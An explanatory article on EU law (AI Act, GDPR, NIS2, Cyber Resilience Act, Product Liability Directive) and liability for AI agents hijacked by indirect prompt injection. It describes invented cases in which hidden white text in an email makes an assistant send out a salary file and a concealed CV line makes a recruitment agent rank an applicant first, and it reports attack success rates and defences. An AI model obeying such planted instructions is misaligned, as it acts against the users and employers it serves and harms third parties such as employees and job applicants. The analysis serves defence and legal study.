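# Who is responsible under EU law when an AI agent is hijacked by injected content

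## How injected content hijacks an agent, and who stands behind the agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, files, browsers or payment systems. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also find the invoice, check it against the order and pay it. To do this, the agent has to read material written by other people, including strangers to the company that runs it. Indirect prompt injection, or "injection", means hiding instructions in that material so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. An agent that has followed such instructions is called hijacked.

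The European Union has no law specifically on hijacked agents, but five general laws each cover part of the problem. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models they are built on, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. NIS2 is a directive on the security of organisations in important sectors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, and the new Product Liability Directive entitles people harmed by defective products to compensation. National negligence law and contracts between companies fill some of the gaps. The law firm Steptoe describes this as a layered and overlapping set of instruments. A company behind a hijacked agent may face a fine, a claim for compensation, both or neither, depending on which of these rules apply to it and in what role.

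### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These sources deserve very different degrees of trust, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process them all together. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, then another. Nothing in this computation marks some text as instructions and other text as material only to be read.

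Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the value the visitor typed, so that the database never runs the value as a command. This fix relies on a distinction between commands and data that language models lack, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

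Developers tag the parts of the sequence to separate the user's text from text returned by a tool, which the model should treat as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how the model processes those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. When they applied the classifier to passages whose tag and style disagreed, it identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when the tag marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

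*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that does not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats even the definition of "separating instructions from data" as an open research question. Part of the difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an assistant to "deal with" a colleague's message is asking it to follow instructions in the data, and a blanket rule against doing so would make the assistant much less useful.

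### One email, step by step

In an invented example, a haulage company in Antwerp gives its office staff an email assistant that can read the inbox, search the shared drive and send mail. On Monday, the payroll clerk asks it to summarise the weekend's messages. One of them, from an unknown sender, looks like a brochure for warehouse shelving. It ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to find the latest salary file and send it to an outside address.

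The standing instructions and the clerk's request enter the sequence first. The model then outputs a call to the mail tool. The program around the model runs that call and pastes the messages' text into the sequence, including the white letters, because colour makes no difference to the model. The model is now continuing a text that contains requests from both the clerk and a stranger. If it follows the stranger's, it next outputs a search for the salary file. The program runs this call like the first one, and the search succeeds because the clerk is allowed to open the file. A third call sends the file out as an attachment. The assistant then finishes the original task and gives the clerk a tidy summary with one line about shelving.

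The attacker never stole a password or broke into the company's network. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes such attacks as making the agent act against the user's intentions while using its own legitimate permissions. The possible damage therefore depends on those permissions. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the assistant in Antwerp had been unable to send mail, it could have read the same hidden sentence but could not have emailed the file out.

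The model might also have ignored the sentence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and EU law draws a similar line. Article 6 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) defines an "incident" as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An event that could have done so but did not is a "near miss". The arrival of the salary file in a stranger's mailbox is therefore an incident, whereas if the model had read the same brochure and summarised it correctly, that would have been at most a near miss.

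*When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), by the German law firm Heuking, distinguishes this indirect attack from "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types words meant to get round the system's restrictions. In a direct injection the user is the wrongdoer, and an employer can forbid the behaviour or discipline the employee. The clerk in Antwerp did nothing wrong by asking an email assistant for a summary. That is what the product is for, so a supplier would struggle to call it misuse.

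The distinction can also affect how much compensation an injured person receives. Under Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, a court may reduce compensation because the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party's act helped cause the damage. A person who deliberately subverts their own agent therefore risks losing some or all of their claim, but a hijacking by a stranger does not reduce the victim's claim.

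### The parties

The attacker wrote the hidden sentence and is the obvious wrongdoer, but the victims may never learn who that is, and a right to compensation from an anonymous sender is worth very little. The host of the content carried the sentence to the agent. The host here is a mail service, but elsewhere it could be a shop, a forum or any other site where outsiders can post. A host may not know that it is displaying an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) shows that browsing agents, chatbots with web search and small custom tools that watch a page for changes all mix their developers' instructions with content from third parties.

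Three businesses stand behind the agent. The model provider developed the language model and supplies it to others. The integrator built the email assistant on that model, chose its tools and sold it. The deploying firm, the haulage company, uses the assistant in its work and connected it to the inbox and the shared drive. Better training by the model provider might have made the model less likely to follow the hidden sentence. The integrator could have required the clerk's confirmation before any attachment left the company, and the haulage company could have kept salary files out of the assistant's reach. Steptoe warns that responsibility may be hard to allocate among so many actors, and in this example each company can point to a precaution that another omitted.

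The last group is the injured persons, in this case the drivers whose pay and bank details a stranger now has. They had no say in whether their employer used an agent.

One company can hold several of the business roles. A model provider that sells its own email assistant is also an integrator. The AI Act's definition of a "downstream provider" covers a company that builds a system on a model it supplied itself. A bank that buys a model and builds an agent for its own staff is both integrator and deploying firm. A company that trains the model, builds the agent and uses it internally holds all three roles, so it has no supplier of the model or the agent to blame.

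### Why an agent is an AI system under the AI Act

The AI Act does not define "agent". The word is not among the seventy terms in the Act's current list of definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added definitions for two classes of smaller company and rewrote the one for "safety component", but did not define agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate. They read the Act as regulating systems by what they do, so that lawmakers need not revise it each time engineers change the architecture.

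An agent must therefore fit the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) deal with that definition, which has seven elements by the count in Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it*. The email assistant can be checked against each:

- It is a machine-based system.
- It operates with some autonomy, since it chooses its tool calls without the clerk approving each one.
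- It may adapt after deployment. The word in the Act is "may", so an agent that never learns anything still qualifies.
- It has an objective, which the clerk supplied.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Its outputs include content (the summary) and decisions (which file to open).
- Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment, as the departed salary file demonstrates.

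Nannini and colleagues also conclude that an agent satisfies every element, and they see the last one as what separates agents from systems that only produce text. The European Commission likewise says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on its help site, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary".

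Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the Act's definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The wording gives this concern some support, because Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and sending a file is none of these in ordinary speech. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and a tool call is itself text that the model generates. The objection therefore seems too weak to take the email assistant outside the Act. Many of the Act's duties depend on what the agent is for, however, so falling within the Act does not by itself settle which duties apply.

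The classification also means that when an integrator builds on someone else's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately, each with its own provider.

### What each law calls the three businesses

The other laws use different titles. Under the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the "controller" decides why and how an organisation processes personal data, and the "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The Product Liability Directive uses the term "manufacturer", and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13 includes developers of software, including AI systems, in that class. The table gives each business's usual position when three separate companies fill the three roles.

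| Law | What it protects | Model provider | Integrator | Deploying firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Provider of an AI system | Deployer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The cybersecurity of products on the EU market | Manufacturer, if it markets the model as a separate software component | Manufacturer | No title |
| NIS2 | The network and information systems behind important services | Essential or important entity, if its own sector and size qualify | Essential or important entity, on the same condition | Essential or important entity, on the same condition |
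| GDPR | People whose personal data others process | Usually a processor, for data that pass through the agent | Usually a processor, where it hosts the agent | Usually the controller |
| Product Liability Directive | People whom a defective product injures, or whose private property or data it damages | Component manufacturer | Manufacturer | No title, unless it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it |

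The NIS2 row differs from the others because that directive classifies organisations by sector and size, not by their part in building or running the agent.

A company that both builds and uses an agent may count as its manufacturer under one law but not another. The bank that builds an agent for its own staff is a provider under the AI Act, which covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It is a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive for much the same reason. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, however, defines a manufacturer as someone who also markets the product under their own name or trademark. The bank does not market the agent, so on that wording it falls outside the definition.

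### Regulatory duty and civil liability

A regulatory duty is an obligation to the public that an authority enforces, usually through fines. Civil liability is an obligation to compensate someone who has suffered damage. A law can settle who has a regulatory duty without settling who is civilly liable.

If an authority fines the integrator in Antwerp for neglecting its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, none of that money goes to the drivers. Recital 122 of the act suggests that governments consider spending the revenue on cybersecurity policy. A civil court would decide separately whether the integrator owes the drivers anything, and it would need a separate legal basis for an award. Heuking makes the same distinction for the AI Act, listing fines separately from claims for organisational negligence or breach of contract.

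In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have supplied part of that missing basis by adapting national fault-based liability to AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the Parliament's internal market committee thought the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. As a result, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), fault-based claims generally revert to national tort law. The drivers' case against a careless integrator may therefore end differently in Belgium and in Poland.

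The GDPR contains both kinds of rule. It imposes duties that authorities enforce, and Article 82, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) also contains, gives anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement a right to compensation from the controller or processor. A claim under Article 82 is probably the drivers' best route, though they would have to show an infringement and not merely a leak.

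The Product Liability Directive deals only with compensation, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It would do little for the drivers. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally, but copying a salary file does not destroy or corrupt it. The haulage company could not claim in its own right, because the directive gives the right to compensation only to natural persons.

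A breach of a regulatory duty can still help someone who does have a claim. Under Article 10 of the European Union's directive, a court presumes that a product is defective once the claimant shows that it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. If a hijacked agent had wiped a driver's family photographs, and the driver proved that the integrator ignored such a requirement, the driver would not have to prove the defect separately. The integrator would have to rebut the presumption.

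## What current defences achieve, and what the law means by adequate security

To use that presumption, the driver would first have to establish what the mandatory requirement obliged the integrator to do. EU law seldom prescribes particular security measures. Most of the relevant laws require "appropriate" security and leave authorities and courts to decide, usually after an incident, whether a company's precautions were good enough.

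### Three versions of one test

| | AI Act, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 32 | NIS2, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Controllers and processors | Essential and important entities |
| Standard | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" | "appropriate and proportionate" measures |
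| What counts in judging it | "the relevant circumstances and the risks" | "the state of the art, the costs of implementation", the type of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people | The state of the art, relevant standards, cost, the entity's size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents |
| Duties beyond prevention | To "detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, where appropriate | To be able to restore data after an incident, and to test the measures regularly, where appropriate | To "prevent or minimise the impact of incidents" |

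Article 15 of the AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, so it would not normally apply to an ordinary email assistant, whereas the GDPR's security duty covers any agent that handles personal data. Article 15 also does not mention cost. A hospital defending its security under NIS2 can point to the expense of a safer design, but the provider of a recruitment agent would have to argue more indirectly that the expense made the design inappropriate in the circumstances. Article 8 does make the state of the art relevant to all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

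None of the three laws defines "state of the art". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its 1978 Kalkar decision about a nuclear reactor, placed the phrase between the rules that practitioners generally accept and the latest science. That ruling does not bind anyone interpreting EU law, but the scale is useful. Restricting a program's permissions is long-settled practice. Filters that suppliers already ship with their agents probably count as state of the art, while a design that exists only in a research paper probably does not yet.

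In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the theft of data by hackers from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak to outsiders does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. So when nobody can remove a weakness, a company has to show that it reduced the likelihood of an attack, and the damage an attack could do, to a level that fits the risk. The obvious evidence for the likelihood is the measured rate at which attacks succeed.

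### How often injections succeed in tests

Anthropic published the results below in September 2026 in the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is a technical report that accompanies a model's release. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Type of agent | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
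|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use (operating a screen) | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Probes protected the coding and computer-use agents by inspecting what a tool returned before the model acted on it. The browsing agent also had a classifier that blocked dangerous tool calls. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan optimised Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic describes this as deliberately permissive, since a real attacker does not know the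 target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. For the browsing test, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The two coding rows describe the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Only the attacker changed, and the success rate rose sixfold with a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it goes out of date as attackers improve. All 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test that VentureBeat reported in February 2026. The stronger version of Shade later succeeded in 91% of its attempts on a newer model, Claude Opus 5, without probes.

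Computer-use agents, by contrast, have become harder to hijack. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 0.07% for Fable 5.1 seven months later looks like a large improvement, although the two tests were not identical.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, which it developed with model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on many models, and spread them across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1, without defences specific to injection, succeeded in 0.1% of cases on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, the best had a success rate for attacks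 of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. These comparisons are rough, because other developers' public services may have had extra safeguards switched on.

The benchmark also shows how quickly such figures become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September card, the model's rate is 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added and the tests changed how they handled blocked requests.

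PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an independent test of 22 models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, gives less reassuring figures for the newest models. The company inserted attacks that were modelled on real ones and aimed to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to systems. They succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error are wide (2.2 percentage points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon), and the leaderboard gives one figure per model, with no separate result for added safeguards. The results are labelled "k=5", which in such tests usually means five attempts per case.

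Most of the gap between PromptArmor's 10% and Anthropic's 1% probably comes from differences in the tasks and attacks, since Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be ten times weaker than the version before it. The companies also have different incentives, as PromptArmor is a security vendor that advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates, while Anthropic sells the model. A deploying firm that wants to prove its security was appropriate would do better to test its own agent than to rely on either number.

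### From one attempt to many

Even a 0.1% success rate per attempt matters for an agent that reads email, because it processes text from outsiders all day. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 - p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 - (1 - p)^n.

Suppose that p is 0.1% for the haulage company's assistant. The chance that at least one of 100 malicious emails hijacks it is then 1 - 0.999^100, or about 10%. For 1,000 emails, it is about 63%. The attacker can also target many assistants at once. Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes, and if p is 0.1% for each, the sender could expect about one hijacked agent.

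The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Anthropic's figures show that these assumptions can be badly wrong. In the computer-use test, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded. The formula would predict a breach in about four of the 14 scenarios, but all five successes occurred in one. In coding, attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded at a rate of 9.26%. Over 200 attempts, the formula would predict a practically certain breach in every scenario, but nine of the 40 had none. Some set-ups are much easier to attack than others. An average rate therefore overstates the share of set-ups that an attacker will eventually breach and understates the danger to the weak ones.

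Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from failures, which raises p, or if the firm notices failed attempts and blocks the sender, which reduces n. Nor are they independent across companies, because an email that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on others with the same model and settings. An integrator may therefore face many claims at once.

No attack succeeded in Anthropic's 110 browsing scenarios with safeguards on. But if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a breach in nearly 3% of similar situations. The test also used attacks that had worked on an older model, and nobody had tuned them to defeat the new safeguards.

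### Defences inside the model and limits outside it

Training and filtering both try to stop the agent from following a hidden instruction. Only the model provider controls the model's original training, although an integrator may be able to train a copy further. Filters can come from the model provider, the integrator or a specialist vendor. The integrator can also tag outside text as data, which David C considers worthwhile. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. The deploying firm has little influence over these defences beyond choosing a product and leaving its protections on.

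These defences can interfere with one another. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter reroutes suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An integrator that chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would have been relying mostly on Opus 4.8 in that test. It could not have fixed this through retraining, but it could have switched on the probes.

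Limits outside the model work even after the agent has followed the attacker's instructions. David C recommends "deterministic" safeguards, meaning ordinary program rules that do not depend on a language model's judgement. The simplest is least privilege, which gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent that reads someone's text should keep only the privileges that person would have. Once the assistant in Antwerp opened the shelving brochure, it would lose access to the salary files, because the stranger who wrote the brochure has no right to see them.

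Isolation is a stronger defence. In a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model plans the tool calls without seeing outside content, while another reads that content but has no tools. A hidden instruction therefore cannot add a step to the plan, though it can still corrupt a summary.

Permissions also have a weakness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an agent allowed to read a database and send email can leak data, and that ordinary access control cannot distinguish a harmful combination of permitted actions from a harmless one. The paper proposes a separate program that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. This program could allow the assistant to send email in general but block it from doing so once it had opened a payroll file. The paper is conceptual and reports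 no experiments, and all three authors are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu. Its point about combinations does not depend on the proposed remedy.

Human approval can catch what fixed rules miss, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too many requests and too little time may approve them mechanically. They also warn that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions. Approval is most useful when it is reserved for a few sensitive actions and the screen shows plainly what will leave the company and where it will go.

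The integrator and the deploying firm control most of these limits. The integrator decides whether the product has separate permissions for reading and sending, isolates outside content, and can pause for approval. The deploying firm decides which folders and accounts to connect and who approves which actions. A provider that supplies only the model cannot set any of these limits, but it can document the model's weaknesses so that the other two know what to guard against.

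### Whether an unavoidable weakness excuses the supplier

Security agencies offer little hope of a complete fix. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to manage injection as a residual risk and to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) called indirect prompt injection an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications in the title of a July 2023 warning. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has recommended security by design for autonomous agents, but that recommendation does not address whether prevention is possible. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which as a supplier has reason to be optimistic, acknowledged in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

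A supplier could build a defence on these statements. The law requires appropriate security, the experts agree that nobody can offer immunity from injection, and a successful attack does not prove that the precautions were inadequate. If the supplier's model also resists injection about as well as any on the market, it is hard to say what more the supplier should have done. This is a respectable argument for a company that supplies only the model.

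The argument that a language model cannot be made reliable is much weaker for anyone who builds or runs the whole agent, because none of the three duties concerns the model alone. Article 15 applies to AI systems, Article 32 to the processing of personal data, and Article 21 to the networks and information systems an organisation uses. A company that cannot make the model reliable can still decide what the system around it is able to do. Companies are also expected, under Articles 15 and 21, to deal with attacks that get through. Prompt injection has been a named weakness since 2022, so a supplier can hardly call it unforeseeable and is unlikely to gain much from the product liability defence for defects that nobody could yet have discovered.

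On this reading, the agencies' pessimism means that the integrator and the deploying firm must do more. If they cannot eliminate the chance of an attack, they have to reduce the damage it could cause, and restricting an agent's permissions is usually cheap. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the AI Act. They argue that any standard giving effect to its cybersecurity requirement for agents, as the draft prEN 18282 is meant to do, must logically address how the system manages privileges outside the model. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. On that reasoning, a court could find that the only appropriate measure was not to deploy the agent.

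This second inference seems the better one, but it does not settle how tight the limits must be. The assistant in Antwerp could have summarised email without permission to send attachments, so leaving that permission on by default would be difficult to defend. An agent that pays invoices is a harder case, because the dangerous permission, making payments, is the reason for buying it. The integrator could restrict payments to known suppliers and require approval for a new bank account or a large sum, but each check would bring back some of the work the customer wanted to save. GDPR Article 32 and NIS2 Article 21 let a company take that extra work into account, but neither sets an acceptable number of fraudulent payments a year.

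## The AI Act's security rule applied to a recruitment agent and a doctored CV

Article 15 of the AI Act lists particular kinds of attack on AI, unlike the security duties in the GDPR and NIS2. It covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose use brings them under the Act's strictest requirements. Recruitment is one such use, and job applicants have an obvious motive to manipulate the software that screens them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act in July, the high-risk rules for recruitment apply from 2 December 2027. The case below applies the law as it will stand then.

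### Hidden text in real CVs

Mohan Zhang of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment service hireEZ for text that a program can extract but a person cannot see. In a PDF, such text can be white, tiny or beyond the visible edge of the page. According to a Japanese summary of the study, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), the researchers found hidden text meant to influence selection in 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

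Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, overstated the finding by reporting that all of these contained hidden instructions. More than nine in ten contained no command. They mostly held lists of skills for a machine to match against the job advertisement. The share without commands was 90.5% among the 993 CVs flagged in a matching service and 95.7% among the 1,037 flagged in employers' own application systems. Roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400, contained a direct instruction.

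The longer record does not clearly support Nordqvist's description of the practice as spreading rapidly. The share of CVs with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers did not test whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, but Loupia (2026) reports in *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is watching the practice. An employer that receives 7,000 applications a year should expect about five with a hidden command, at a rate of one in 1,400.

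### Why a screening agent is high-risk

Suppose a supermarket chain in Lyon buys a screening agent from an integrator. The agent opens each application, scores it against the advertisement and ranks the applicants. It invites the top five to interview and sends everyone else a rejection. Two hundred people apply to manage a warehouse. One of them, who has little relevant experience, adds a line in white text telling any AI system that reads the CV to give it the highest score. The agent ranks him first, and the woman who would have come fifth receives a rejection.

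Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the recitals, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that screens CVs falls within point 4(a) no matter how its provider describes the technology.

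Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's performance at work. Scoring applicants on their work history seems a clear example, even if a recruiter makes the final choice, so the integrator probably can't rely on the exemption.

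### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

The cybersecurity rule is in Article 15(5). Nannini and colleagues cite it as Article 15(4), its number in the Commission's 2021 proposal. In the adopted Act, Article 15(4) covers errors and faults.

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change its "use, outputs or performance". The applicant in Lyon is a third party, since he works for neither the integrator nor the chain. It is harder to say whether he is "unauthorised", because the word describes the person rather than the act, and the chain's invitation entitled him to apply. A supplier could argue that the rule covers only intruders and so does not apply to an invited applicant.

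That argument overstates what the chain permitted. The chain allowed the applicant to submit information for assessment, but not to decide the score. Under EU criminal law on attacks against information systems, the test is similarly whether the owner authorised the particular access or interference, so having some right to use a system is not a complete defence. Recital 76 of the AI Act also describes the attackers as "malicious third parties", which refers to their intentions more than their access rights.

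The rest of Article 15(5) also supports the wider reading. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which people can often deliver through a channel open to them, such as a camera in a public place or an image upload form. If permission to send an input put the sender outside the rule, this item would cover very little. A court would therefore probably treat the applicant as unauthorised. It might hesitate over a recruiter at the chain who planted an instruction to help a friend, because an employee of the deploying firm is not a third party in the ordinary sense.

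The phrase "use, outputs or performance" is easier to apply, because a ranking is an output. The word "attempts" matters more, because it means a system must be resilient before any attack succeeds. An authority could therefore act against an undefended agent without waiting for a victim. As under the GDPR, one successful attack does not by itself prove a breach.

The attacker must also act "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The AI Act does not define a vulnerability, but NIS2 defines it as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", and a model that follows a stranger's commands is at least susceptible. That definition counts against an integrator who might say that there was no flaw to exploit because following text is what language models do. In Lyon, the program that extracts text from the PDF also had a weakness, which an engineer can correct: it passed on the white letters without checking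 whether a person could see them.

Article 15(5) then lists the attacks that a provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate":

- **Data poisoning and model poisoning.** These corrupt the training data or the pre-trained components of a model. A doctored CV reaches a finished model, so neither normally fits. It could become data poisoning if the integrator later trained the agent on past applications.
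- **Inputs designed to cause a mistake.** This is the closest fit. The Act gives "adversarial examples" as another name for such inputs, a term best known from research on image classifiers, where small changes to a picture make a model misidentify it. One could object that the agent in Lyon read the white text correctly and simply obeyed it. But its task was to rank applicants by suitability, and by that measure the result was a mistake.
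- **Confidentiality attacks.** These would be relevant if the hidden line had told the agent to send out other applicants' CVs. The term often refers to extracting a model's training data, but nothing in the wording confines it to that.
- **Model flaws.** This item is broad enough to include a model's inability to separate instructions from data.

The list is a minimum, because the measures "shall include" these items. An attack that matches none of them can still fall under the general duty of resilience.

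Not every dishonest CV is an attack on the system, as three variations show.

| What the CV contains | Is it an injection? | Does Article 15(5) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false degree in visible text | No | Probably not, because the lie would deceive a human reader in the same way |
| A hidden list of skills | No, because it contains no instruction | Probably, because it exploits a difference between what people see and what the program reads |
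| A hidden instruction to rank the applicant first | Yes | Yes, if "unauthorised" has the wider meaning |

The kind of manipulation in the middle row is by far the most common in the hireEZ data, so an integrator that filtered only for commands would miss most of the manipulation that Article 15(5) probably covers.

### What the integrator must do before the sale

Article 9 requires the integrator to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The integrator must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and after the hireEZ study it would struggle to argue that hidden text in CVs is unforeseeable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. For injection, this means setting a maximum acceptable rate of manipulated rankings, which the Act does not specify, before measuring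 the actual rate.

Article 9 also sets an order of remedies. The integrator must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and give deploying firms the information they need. It cannot sell an agent that reads white text and rely on a warning in the manual if a design change would have prevented the problem.

Zhang and colleagues have shown that such changes are feasible. One of their two detection methods checks for suspicious font sizes and colours, then uses a model to assess whether the passage is meant to manipulate selection. The other compares an image of the page with the text that a program extracts from it. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, hireEZ already uses both in its live service, although they sometimes flag innocent CVs. An integrator with no such check would find it difficult to explain why it lacked one when a competitor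 had managed it. An integrator would also need a person to review flagged CVs, since automatic rejection would penalise applicants who had merely used an odd template.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this limit is important for agents because it may leave out unanticipated harms that emerge from their interactions in the real world. The doctored CV is a weak example of this problem, because the provider can anticipate it and design against it.

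Article 13 requires the integrator to give the chain instructions for use. These must state the level of cybersecurity that the integrator tested and that the chain can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For this agent, the instructions should explain that hidden text can change a ranking, how often it did so in tests, and which settings reduce the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an integrator can disclose a model's weaknesses only if the model provider has told it about them.

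Article 43 lets the provider of a recruitment system assess for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements, so nobody outside the company has to check this before the sale. An authority might not examine the integrator's tests until something has gone wrong.

### What the employer must do

The supermarket chain's main duties are in Article 26. It must take technical and organisational measures to use the agent according to the instructions. If the instructions require the hidden-text check to stay on, the chain breaches this duty by turning it off to save time. The chain must also monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the integrator and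 the authority and suspend use.

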